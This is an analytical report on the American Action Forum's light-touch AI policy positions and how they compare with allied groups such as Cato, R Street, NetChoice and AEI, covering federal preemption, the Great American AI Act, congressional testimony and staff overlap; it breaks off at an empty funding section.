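# The American Action Forum and Its Allies in Center-Right AI Policy

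## What the American Action Forum is and what it says about AI

The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right research group in Washington, D.C. It publishes short analyses of federal policy on subjects such as health care, taxes, trade and regulation, and it has written about artificial intelligence since at least January 2019. Its analysts generally favor light regulation of AI. They want the government to apply existing laws, rely on voluntary standards and write new rules only for specific harms. They also want Congress to set a national framework so that companies do not face a different law in each state.

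The group dates from 2009. From 2003 to 2005 its president, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, directed the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what bills will cost. He was then chief economic policy adviser to John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. The American Action Forum says in its publicity that it aims for "a smaller, smarter government" and hopes to shape the next generation of political leaders.

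AAF is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the tax category for charities and educational bodies, and it has a politically active sister organization, the American Action Network. According to AAF's *About* page, no political group controls the organization, and it takes no policy positions of its own; the views in its papers belong to the experts who wrote them. "AAF's position" is therefore shorthand for what its analysts have published under its name, which is fair enough on AI because successive analysts have made much the same arguments.

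The American Action Forum is small. ProPublica's *American Action Forum Inc* page, which collects the group's tax filings, shows revenue of $3.98 million in the year to June 2024, down from $5.67 million in the year to June 2015. The group spent $3.75 million in the year to June 2024, about 61 percent of it on pay. The 2024 filing names seven paid officers and key employees, including directors of fiscal, competition and financial services policy, but none with technology in their title.

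A technology and innovation policy analyst, currently Angela Luna, does most of AAF's AI work. Her AAF page lists her subjects as copyright, the workforce, AI openness, privacy and transparency. Before joining AAF, she was a Google Public Policy Fellow at the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank. Joshua Levine held the same title at AAF in 2023. Will Rinehart wrote AAF's primer on AI regulation in January 2019.

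### The basic concepts

Much of AAF's argument rests on a contrast between two default rules for new technology. Under one, *permissionless innovation*, a company may build and sell a new technology without prior approval unless someone shows that it does serious harm. The *Technology and Innovation* page of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, describes this as a presumption that experiments are allowed. A startup relies on that presumption when it puts a résumé-writing chatbot on the market without applying to any agency.

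The *precautionary principle* reverses the burden of proof by requiring the maker to show first that the technology is safe enough. Under American drug law, for example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective.

*Light-touch regulation* is close to the permissionless end but still gives the government a role. Regulators rely first on existing law and voluntary standards, and add rules only for specific, demonstrated harms. If a bank's AI system turned down loan applicants because of their race, for example, regulators would enforce existing discrimination laws, and Congress would write a new rule only if those laws turned out to have a gap.

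*Federal preemption* means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A current example is the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment on June 4, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill contains a three-year preemption clause.

That bill deals largely with *frontier models*. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, written for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) defined them as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier, so a law that fixes its definition to one year's technology will soon cover the wrong systems. Sexton accepted the computing power used to train a model as a workable proxy for the frontier, but wanted definitions that track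 capability as it changes.

### The 2020 case for a light touch

AAF first defended this approach in full in response to the first Trump administration. *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (Axios, January 7, 2020) reported that the White House had drafted ten principles for agencies that might regulate AI and had warned them against doing too much. Under the draft, agencies should not try to regulate all risk out of the market. They should remove existing rules that hindered AI, and add new ones only where the need was demonstrable or where state and local governments might otherwise set a national standard by default.

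Dan Bosch, then AAF's director of regulatory policy, endorsed the draft on January 22 in the forum's *Trump Administration Outlines Approach to Regulating AI* (2020). He assumed that companies would innovate more if regulators left them alone, and that this innovation would raise productivity and, in turn, economic growth. He added that AI could make some activities safer, especially transport, so a rule written to prevent accidents might cause them by delaying safer machines.

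In a press release issued the same day, American Action Forum's *How Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), Bosch acknowledged that heavier regulation could reduce risks in some cases but argued that the gains from innovation outweigh those risks. He did not quantify either. His analysis depends mostly on this claim, which is a judgment about the future of a technology then at a very early stage.

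His one worked example is the Federal Railroad Administration's decision in May 2019 to withdraw an Obama-era proposal to require at least two crew members on trains. The agency had found too little evidence that the rule would improve safety, and it thought the rule would hold back automated trains that might one day be safer than trains with human drivers. It also asserted that its decision preempted state crew-size laws, which was still being litigated when Bosch wrote. Bosch's claim that steps like this "prove the value" of a light touch is too strong, because the safer automated trains were still a hope. The case does show an agency sensibly declining to impose a rule whose benefit it could not demonstrate.

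Some critics had called the guidance too vague to be useful. Bosch replied that a light-touch policy should itself be light-touch, and that agencies with expertise in their fields should decide whether any rule was needed.

Bosch left open how bad a harm must be before it justifies a rule. AAF addressed that question on March 9, 2020, in a formal comment to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office responsible for the guidance. American Action Forum's *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) reserves regulatory action for "highly probable, real, irreversible, catastrophic harms" and warns against rules based on broad concerns or worst cases. If a harm must meet all of those conditions, a disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening would not justify regulation, however many people it would kill.

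Elsewhere the comment sets a lower bar for narrower measures. On biased AI systems, it suggests better data, more transparency, a more diverse workforce and "narrowly tailored regulations" for real and specific harms, after a check on whether anti-discrimination law already covers the problem. For AAF in 2020, then, a specific harm that was already visible could justify a narrow rule, but restricting an otherwise beneficial technology required something close to a probable catastrophe. The comment treats Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about catastrophic AI as "the most extreme dystopian conclusions" and does not examine them further, although it asks agencies to work out which technologies truly pose existential risks.

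The comment favors "soft law", such as voluntary consensus standards, pilot programs and official guidance, over formal rules. Its reason is that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, and an agency can revise guidance more quickly than a regulation. The comment also acknowledges a concern common on the right, that governing through guidance could let agencies extend their power without accountability.

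AAF was more accommodating toward the states in 2020 than one might expect. In its comment, it praised state programs that let companies test financial technology and autonomous vehicles, and saw value in states trying different policies when the effects stay within their borders. It supported federal preemption where state laws formed a disruptive patchwork, and expected many questions about AI to need a federal answer.

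### The compendium and the legislation tracker

By 2025 AAF had enough material to gather into American Action Forum's *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence*. It probably predates that July, because it lists a piece on the "forthcoming" AI Action Plan and none on the finished one. The ten pieces fall under five themes:

- **U.S. policy and global competitiveness:** three pieces, two on export controls for AI chips and one on open-source AI
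- **Legislation and governance:** three pieces, on the Biden administration's approach, the change of policy in Trump's second term, and what interested parties wanted from the Action Plan
- **Intellectual property:** two pieces, on AI as an inventor under patent law and on a bill to protect creative work from AI copying
- **Market dynamics:** one piece, on the Justice Department's antitrust investigation of the chip company Nvidia
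- **Youth online safety:** one primer on AI, children and social media

Only some of these pieces argue for a policy. AAF says that export controls on chips will not keep the United States ahead, and it wants investment in research, talent and access to data. It also suggests that lawmakers consider revising patent rules that recognize only human inventors. The open-source piece, by contrast, weighs collaboration against misuse, and the Nvidia piece describes the investigation and what it could mean for competition. The children's primer recommends "balanced policies", which few people would oppose. Judging by AAF's summaries, none of the ten focuses mainly on testing frontier models or preventing catastrophic accidents.

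Levine launched American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* (2023) on December 1, 2023. The tracker is almost entirely descriptive and is meant to give a short summary of each federal AI bill, its means of enforcement and its potential impact. AAF sorts the bills into five categories by intent, including "Mitigating Harms" and "Workforce Development", and says it updates the list every two weeks.

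A 2026 entry in the American Action Forum's (AAF) tracker covers Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which would make chatbot companies set up family accounts for children under 13 and obtain a parent's verifiable consent before a teenager could open an account. The bill would also ban advertising that targets either group. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it. AAF describes the bill without saying whether it is a good idea or whether the duties it places on companies are compatible with light-touch regulation. This is useful to a congressional aide who needs to know what a bill does, but it means that a bill's presence in the tracker is not evidence that AAF supports or opposes it.

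### The 2025 verdict on the AI Action Plan

AAF took a clearer position when the second Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan contained 103 federal policy actions. It directed agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI development, and it proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with restrictive AI laws. In *The AI Action Plan*, AAF called the plan a solid first step but explained that the executive branch can only press and persuade, while Congress alone can create a lasting national framework. It asked Congress for a framework that would combine a light-touch approach with "targeted safeguards" against specific harms.

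AAF's emphasis had changed since 2020, when Bosch was content to let agencies work out the details under flexible guidance. By 2025 AAF wanted a statute, mainly because state legislators had introduced around 700 AI-related bills in 2024.

AAF says nearly every small business now uses AI for tasks such as marketing or bookkeeping. It argues that if each state writes its own AI law, these businesses will face legal confusion, higher compliance costs and fewer tools to choose from, while developers will spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on research. As a result, AAF says, the country will lose ground to competitors such as China. AAF cites a study in which compliance could make up 17 percent of the total cost of building an AI system.

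The evidence is not enough to support the argument. The figure of 700 counts bills introduced, and most bills never become law. The 17 percent figure covers all compliance, including with ethical standards, so it does not show how much of the expense comes from differences between state laws, which is the part that preemption would remove. It is also a share of the cost of *building* AI, whereas the small businesses in AAF's account mostly use systems built by others. Developers may well pass their costs on to customers, but AAF does not estimate how much.

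AAF also set out the critics' case that preemption without a federal replacement would leave consumers exposed, and that states can test protections which Congress may later copy. It noted that states could still use general laws against fraud, deception and civil rights violations. It added that the plan's main way of pressuring states, attaching conditions to AI funding, could face a legal limit. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money to make them expand the program, and a court might take a similar view of harsh conditions on AI funding.

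AAF described three models: a light touch, uniform national standards, and a risk-based framework that concentrates on high-impact uses such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. It preferred the light touch, calling it "a promising means" of combining innovation with safeguards, and again cited the pacing problem to argue that heavy rules would soon be out of date. It did not say which safeguards it had in mind or whether, for example, a frontier developer should have to report a serious accident. It said the first step must be to identify where safeguards are most needed, and it left that step to Congress.

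### AAF's view in 2026

Events since then have supported part of AAF's complaint about relying on the executive. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported that the administration had moved from its hands-off vision to case-by-case interventions in particular companies, voluntary frameworks and executive actions, with few published standards. That looks much like the unaccountable soft law that AAF worried about in its 2020 comment.

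Luna takes the same general position in milder language. In her outlook for the year, the American Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI*, she put infrastructure and regulation at the center of the AI agenda and said that success would depend partly on "governance frameworks that ensure deployment while minimizing risks." That wording puts deployment ahead of reducing risk, an order of priorities similar to Bosch's. When the GAAIA draft appeared that summer, she addressed frontier models directly in an analysis that mostly describes the draft's features and potential challenges.

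AAF's position on child safety is less clear. *Angela Luna*, Luna's profile at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, lists a February 24, 2026 panel titled "Challenging the Arguments Behind Youth Social Media Bans". The title suggests that the organizers opposed such bans, though not necessarily that Luna did.

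## How AAF's position compares with those of its allies

Five other organizations argue for much the same approach to AI as AAF: the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), NetChoice and the Abundance Institute. Calling them allies could mean that they reach the same conclusions as AAF, campaign alongside it, or have employed the same people. Groups can agree about a bill without coordinating, and analysts who change jobs may also change their views. AAF agrees with these groups on many points and has exchanged staff with several of them, but there is much less evidence that it campaigns with them.

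### The five groups

The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington. Its main writer on AI is Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow whose tone is sharper than AAF's. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman replied in R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill contained some of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation.

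Jennifer Huddleston and Juan Londoño write about AI at Cato, a libertarian think tank. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) restated four principles she first set out in 2023: lawmakers should check whether existing rules already cover a concern, prevent a patchwork of state laws, improve education about AI, and put safeguards on the government's own use of it. The first two are close to AAF's position, and the last is a typical libertarian concern.

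AEI, a large center-right think tank, has no position on AI to compare with AAF's because its scholars express their own views. One of them, James Pethokoukis, opposes the proposed ban as strongly as Thierer does. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for the ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

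NetChoice is a trade association that speaks for its member companies, so it has a direct interest in the rules it comments on, which a think tank does not necessarily have. But its language is similar to AAF's. *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, which NetChoice published in 2025, called for a policy grounded in permissionless innovation and praised a House committee for advancing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

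The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Neil Chilson is its head of AI policy.

### The January 2026 letter

The best evidence of joint action is a letter that 43 people sent to members of Congress on January 28, 2026, on behalf of their organizations. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for temporary preemption of some state AI laws while Congress works on a national framework. Thierer signed for R Street, Chilson for the Abundance Institute and Amy Bos for NetChoice. The other signers included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, two more technology trade associations and, somewhat surprisingly, eleven think tanks that work mainly on state policy.

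The letter makes much the same case against a patchwork of state laws as AAF made in 2025, with an emphasis on startups, which cannot absorb compliance costs as easily as large firms. Like AAF, the signers do not estimate the cost of differences between state laws. They also do not say which laws Congress should preempt or for how long.

AAF, Cato and AEI did not sign the letter, but that doesn't mean they oppose it. Cato's analysts favor preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) insisted that a federal AI framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute." AAF and AEI plausibly stay off such letters because they take no policy positions as organizations, and the signers were writing on behalf of theirs. The letter documents a coalition that includes three of the five groups, but it is not evidence that AAF is part of it.

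### What the Great American AI Act would do

GAAIA, the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, is a better test of whether the groups agree, because it combines the preemption they want with new duties on AI companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the main provisions:

- **Safety frameworks:** A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish, and follow, a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, deciding when to deploy a model and protecting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
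- **Model reports:** A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, including its risk assessments and the steps taken to reduce the risks.
- **Incident reports:** A developer must tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Outside audits:** The large developers must hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, to check whether they follow their frameworks and whether the frameworks are good enough.
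- **A permanent evaluation body:** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the government, would get a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also license the auditors.
- **Preemption:** For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically target the development of AI models.

Violations of the transparency rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. No agency would have to approve a model before its release.

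GAAIA's preemption clause is much narrower than the moratorium proposed in 2025. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered state laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. GAAIA leaves states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI, and to enforce general laws such as those against fraud. A state could therefore still regulate how employers use AI to screen job applicants. But according to Trahan's office, cited in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the clause would preempt a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data.

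Some conservatives thought even this went too far. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner reported. In July the sponsors moved ahead with the part of the draft on frontier developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the result, the FRONTIER Act, as a set of national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size.

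### How the groups responded

In 2020 AAF preferred guidance and voluntary standards to formal rules, but its *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* was more skeptical of that approach. The paper observed that both the Biden and Trump administrations had relied on executive orders, voluntary guidelines and agency guidance. These gave developers flexibility when the main worries were chatbot errors and students using AI for homework. The paper argued that they are now "proving insufficient" because frontier systems raise questions about cybersecurity, national security, health care and finance.

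AAF then asked whether GAAIA would be enough. The bill relies on companies to document how they identify and manage risks, and AAF pointed out that AI risks "may be uncertain and difficult to anticipate." In its 2020 comment to the White House budget office, AAF had treated uncertainty about a harm as a reason not to regulate, but in this analysis it treated uncertainty as a reason to doubt that a fairly modest regulation would work. Still, it proposed no stronger duty, such as mandatory government testing, and did not say whether Congress should pass the bill.

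The Cato Institute viewed the bill more favorably, describing its transparency rules as a way of making companies "show their work." A developer would have wide latitude to build a risky model as long as it planned for the risks, and if something went wrong, regulators could use the paper trail to judge whether the company had been negligent. Cato presented this as light-touch regulation, while AAF placed the same 269-page bill between "highly prescriptive and lighter-touch approaches." Readers can therefore no longer infer much from the label "light-touch" about whether a group would accept binding duties on frontier developers.

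A June 2026 order against Anthropic helps explain why a libertarian think tank would welcome such duties. The government used export control law to order the company to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was so complicated that Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. AAF and Cato both cited the episode as evidence that developers need a clear statute, since without one they may face unpredictable orders. The argument is reasonable, but nothing in the official summary of GAAIA would remove the export control power the government used, so officials could still bypass the bill's more orderly process.

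Cato's main worry was that most of the system would expire after three years. Audits would begin a year after the bill passed and happen twice a year, leaving time for about four rounds before the auditors' legal basis lapsed. Cato also warned that AI companies could gain too much influence over the government's licensing of auditors, a problem known as regulatory capture. Still, it preferred outside auditors to government inspectors because using outside auditors would make it harder for officials to block a disfavored company's model with unfounded safety claims.

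NetChoice praised the draft for creating a federal standard but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, which it said could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The bill lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but this would only partly address the objection because auditors would see the unredacted material. NetChoice represents technology companies, which helps explain why it disagrees with Cato about the audits, the provision that does most to let outsiders check whether companies keep their promises.

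AAF and Cato both doubted that the bill could reliably separate development from deployment, though for nearly opposite reasons. AAF noted that developers keep changing a model after its release, through further training and updates, and that most consumer tools run on frontier models. Suppose a state required chatbots to refuse certain requests from children. That looks like a rule about use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that federal law preempts the rule. AAF asked whether states would keep enough authority to deal with such problems, and mentioned children's safety and privacy among the issues the bill largely leaves aside. Cato was more concerned that states would keep too much authority. If companies find it easier to follow California's or New York's deployment rules everywhere, those states will still set national policy.

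R Street's publications suggest that it favors broader preemption than GAAIA offers. In June 2026 Josh Withrow and Thierer criticized a rumored White House deal that would have traded some preemption for three online safety bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act. They warned in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) of "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place and add federal ones. Their criticism was not aimed at GAAIA, but its preemption clause also has large, deliberate exceptions.

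The closest evidence of R Street's position on audits is the 2025 FAQ on the moratorium. In it, Frazier and Thierer argued that bills then pending in New York and Illinois would each impose their own reporting rules and regular outside audits, and that the costs would add up quickly for smaller labs. That objection is weaker against GAAIA, which would set one federal audit rule and apply it only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The FAQ does not show whether R Street would accept such a rule.

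### Preemption with and without a replacement

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another center-right think tank that works on technology, takes a different view on whether federal preemption should come before a national framework. In March 2026, FAI's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* described a consensus, formed after the moratorium fight, that there should be no preemption without an accompanying framework. The January letter had asked for preemption first, with the framework to follow.

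This order matters because Congress may never take the second step. Frazier and Thierer had defended preemption without a replacement by pointing to the 1990s, when Congress limited state interference with telecommunications and state taxes on the internet, and left existing law to handle most problems. The tax example fits, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a weaker precedent because it also imposed substantial federal duties on telephone companies, such as opening their networks to competitors.

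FAI also specified what the framework should contain. It called the White House's proposal an "immensely reasonable baseline" but noted that it had no transparency or testing requirements for frontier companies and no whistleblower protection. It wanted Congress to set national transparency duties "sooner rather than later," and it wanted more resources for technical bodies such as CAISI. GAAIA, released ten weeks later, included transparency duties, whistleblower protection and money for CAISI. On frontier models, FAI has offered Congress considerably more guidance than AAF has.

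The table below compares the groups on the main points of dispute. AEI has no row because its scholars do not share an institutional position. A blank means the group has no clear published view.

| Group | Preemption | Mandatory transparency | Outside audits | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Action Forum | Wants a national framework; asks if GAAIA leaves states enough room | Sees benefits; doubts it will be enough | Same doubt | |
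| Cato Institute | In favor; expects state rules to spill over anyway | In favor | In favor; wary of government licensing | Against |
| NetChoice | In favor | Objects to data sharing | Objects to GAAIA's version | |
| R Street Institute | In favor, and broadly | Against separate state rules | Against separate state rules | |
| Abundance Institute | In favor of a temporary measure | | | |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Only with a national framework | In favor | | |

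The groups in the table agree most on preemption and less on what a federal law should require of developers. AAF is unusual among them in raising the possibility that the bill's safeguards are too weak.

Thierer and Londoño also disagreed about what Congress would do after the midterm elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of both chambers. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that the new Congress would prefer investigations to legislation, and that the patchwork of state laws would keep growing. Londoño was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He reasoned that because the president could veto a heavy-handed bill, Congress would have to settle for a lighter one if it wanted a law at all. But state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing, so Democrats who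 like those laws can wait. Thierer's forecast therefore looks more likely.

### Staff who have worked for several of the groups

AAF's links with the other groups are easiest to document through the careers of its former technology staff. Huddleston was AAF's director of technology and innovation policy before she joined NetChoice, according to *Jennifer Huddleston*, a profile from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado. The Cato Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston* page lists her as a senior fellow there now. Londoño, her colleague at Cato, was a technology and innovation policy analyst at AAF. The Cato Institute's *Juan Londoño* page shows that he then worked at ITIF and at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which signed the January letter.

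Other former AAF staff now work at different policy groups. Will Rinehart, who wrote AAF's 2019 primer on AI regulation, is a senior fellow at AEI. *William Rinehart*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), lists his earlier post as AAF's technology director. Jeffrey Westling worked at R Street before he held the same AAF post and has since moved to ICLE, according to ICLE's *Jeffrey Westling*. Joshua Levine, who launched AAF's legislation tracker in December 2023, had joined the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) by April 2024, according to FAI's *Joshua Levine*. He now directs its work on technology and statecraft, according to George Mason University's *Joshua Levine*.

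Some people hold posts at more than one group. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the moratorium FAQ with Thierer, was already a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute when the Cato Institute (2026) announced in February that he had joined it as an adjunct research fellow.

These careers make it hard to treat agreement among the groups as several independent judgments. For example, AAF and Cato both warn about a patchwork, but two of the people making that argument at Cato used to work on technology policy at AAF. This does not mean that the groups coordinate, or that former staff got their views from AAF. People tend to take jobs at organizations they already agree with, and Huddleston and Rinehart had both been fellows at the Mercatus Center, which promotes permissionless innovation. Former AAF staff also do not always reach the same conclusions. Levine went from AAF to a group that wants binding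 transparency duties for frontier developers.

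## Testimony, Republican ties and the evidence of influence

A group has influence over AI policy if lawmakers do something that they would not have done without it. Access means only that lawmakers listen to the group, and agreement does not require even that, since a senator can reach the same conclusion as AAF without having heard of it. A citation shows that someone in a congressional office found the group's work useful, but politicians often look for sources after they have made up their minds. AAF has access to Republicans on economic policy, and many Republicans agree with it about AI, but there is very little evidence that AAF has changed what any of them did.

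### Who testifies about AI

No one from AAF is known to have testified before Congress on AI, although an older or minor statement may exist. AAF's profile of Jennifer Huddleston, from her time as its technology director, mentions that she had testified before Congress but gives no date or subject.

AAF's president, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, testifies regularly, mostly about taxes, regulation and the federal debt. He addressed the House Budget Committee in *Regulatory Burdens and Economic Growth* (2023), the House Small Business Committee in *Unleashing Main Street's Potential* (2024), and the Joint Economic Committee in *Building on the Success of the TCJA* (2024), about the 2017 tax cuts. Each statement carries a note that the views are his own and not AAF's.

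On September 2, 2026, Holtz-Eakin (2026), in *Less Red Tape, More Opportunity*, told a House subcommittee on workplace policy that costly rules leave companies with less to spend on wages and productivity. In the text published by the American Action Forum, he put the cost of new federal rules at an average of $469 billion a year under Biden and credited the current administration with reducing the burden by $594 billion a year. These figures count the costs of rules to businesses but not the rules' benefits. He asked Congress to make Trump's regulatory budgets, which limit the total cost of the rules that agencies may impose, permanent. Holtz-Eakin did not mention AI, but his proposal could affect it more than many papers that discuss it, because an agency that wanted to require tests of AI models would have to fit the cost of that rule under its limit.

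Congress has heard far more from R Street on AI itself. Adam Thierer has testified on the subject at least six times since March 2024. He first gave *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) to a House Oversight subcommittee that also heard from Huddleston (2024), who was by then at Cato. That June he appeared before the Joint Economic Committee with Brian Miller of AEI, according to Gabby Miller's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024). In 2025 he testified at three House hearings in three months, according to the R Street Institute, and at another that September. AEI's Will Rinehart presented *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, a review of trials and surveys on what AI does for workers and firms, to the Senate Banking Committee in 2026.

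| Date | Witness | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2024 | Thierer (R Street), Huddleston (Cato) | House Oversight subcommittee | The Biden White House's AI policy |
| June 4, 2024 | Thierer, Brian Miller (AEI) | Joint Economic Committee | AI, growth and governance |
| April 8, 2025 | Thierer | House Science subcommittee | The Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| May 21, 2025 | Thierer | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | European and state AI rules |
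| June 5, 2025 | Thierer | House Oversight | The government's own use of AI |
| June 11, 2026 | Rinehart (AEI) | Senate Banking | AI and the economy |

In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2026), a statement to another House subcommittee, Thierer said that he had worked on communications policy for 34 years and had worked closely with members of the committee in the early 1990s. AAF has had at least six people in its technology posts since 2019, and that much turnover makes such relationships hard to build.

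Huddleston and Rinehart both used to run AAF's technology work, so former AAF staff do reach Congress on AI, though on behalf of other groups. Huddleston also submitted a statement to the House's bipartisan AI task force, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, arguing that privacy rules should focus on harm and specific bad actions. House Democrats later pointed out that the task force's report had recommended only that Congress study preemption, and that any preemption be precise in scope. The report did not give preemption the endorsement that Huddleston and others worried about a patchwork of state laws may have hoped for.

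### The moratorium hearing of May 2025

The closest thing to a documented case of influence by one of AAF's allies involves the moratorium on state AI laws. R Street published an article supporting a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. On April 3, 2025, it presented the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). About six weeks later, the committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of that year's budget bill.

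Thierer defended the moratorium before one of the committee's subcommittees on May 21. In his written statement, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025), he credited Congress's light approach to the internet in the 1990s with building a digital economy that supported 8.9 million jobs by 2022. He said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, and asked the subcommittee to imagine someone building an AI product in a dorm room or garage and facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He argued that a pause would give the national market time to develop and help American companies compete with China.

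Thierer responded to the objection that consumers would lose protection by saying that existing law, including the law on defective products, already applies to AI. He said states could still pass rules that treated all technologies alike, as long as they did not interfere with the interstate AI market, and Congress could fill any gaps. He also quoted Democratic governors who shared some of his concerns, including Colorado's Jared Polis, who had endorsed a federal moratorium.

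One of his precedents, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, is weaker than it looks. The act limited safety rules for private human spaceflight, but it mainly restrained a federal agency, which still licensed launches to protect people on the ground. The proposed AI moratorium would have restrained the states without leaving a federal AI regulator in charge.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made the opposing case. She spoke just before Thierer, so she was responding to the proposal more than to his testimony. According to the official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she said that about half of the proposed state legislation dealt with deepfakes, and that states had acted on these well before Congress. Other state bills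 required disclosure to people affected by AI in health care, education or employment. If Kak is right, the figure of 1,000 bills greatly overstates the burden on the developer in the garage. She also said that a few large firms control the resources smaller AI companies need and their routes to customers, which a pause on state laws would not change.

Kak also cited automated systems that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. The Michigan case partly supports Thierer, because existing law eventually produced a remedy when the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. But the accusations dated from 2013 to 2015, and a settlement seven years later is a poor substitute for a rule that prevents such errors.

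R Street could plausibly have influenced the committee, since it made the proposal early and directly. But the May hearing took place after the vote, so it could not have caused it, and technology companies and other groups also wanted preemption. Showing that R Street made the difference would require more evidence, such as a staff member's account of where the text came from.

There is not even a suggestive sequence of this kind for AAF. It supplied no witness and wrote none of the more than 30 letters, statements and articles that the subcommittee put in the record. None of the 33 endnotes in Thierer's statement cites AAF, though two cite work that Rinehart published after leaving it.

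The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* fits the same pattern. The heading does not name the measure, but the list appears to be for the moratorium because it includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta and David Sacks, who was then the White House's AI adviser. It also includes the Abundance Institute, AEI and Cato, but AAF does not appear in its alphabetical place. AEI's presence is a little surprising because its scholars speak for themselves, and it suggests that committees do not always distinguish a scholar's support from an institution's.

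### AAF's political relatives

AAF's strongest tie to the Republican Party is its sister organization, the American Action Network (AAN). An earlier version of AAF's *About* page said that AAF would stay neutral in elections and "by and large" leave direct legislative advocacy to AAN. The current page omits that sentence.

AAN is much larger than AAF, with revenue of about $57 million in 2025. It runs advertising campaigns on policy and supports Republican candidates. People from AAN also run the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that spends to elect Republicans to the House. Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator from Minnesota, chairs AAN and sits on AAF's board.

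The three organizations face different legal limits. AAF, a 501(c)(3) charity, may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying. Publishing nonpartisan analysis and answering a committee's written request for advice do not count toward that limit. AAN, a 501(c)(4) organization, may lobby without limit for its cause and may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. The Congressional Leadership Fund may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors and may not coordinate its advertising with candidates.

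These rules restrict how each organization uses its money, but they allow the two to share board members and AAN to fund AAF's research. AAF could not lawfully give AAN charitable money to pay for campaigns.

The rest of the American Action Forum's board is well connected too. It includes the former Republican representatives Kevin Brady, J.C. Watts and Susan Molinari, and John McKernan, a former governor of Maine. Molinari later led Google's Washington office for several years. A Republican office is probably more likely to open an email from AAF than one from an unknown think tank. That access is an advantage, but it helps a paper on Medicare as much as one on AI.

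### Where the money comes from

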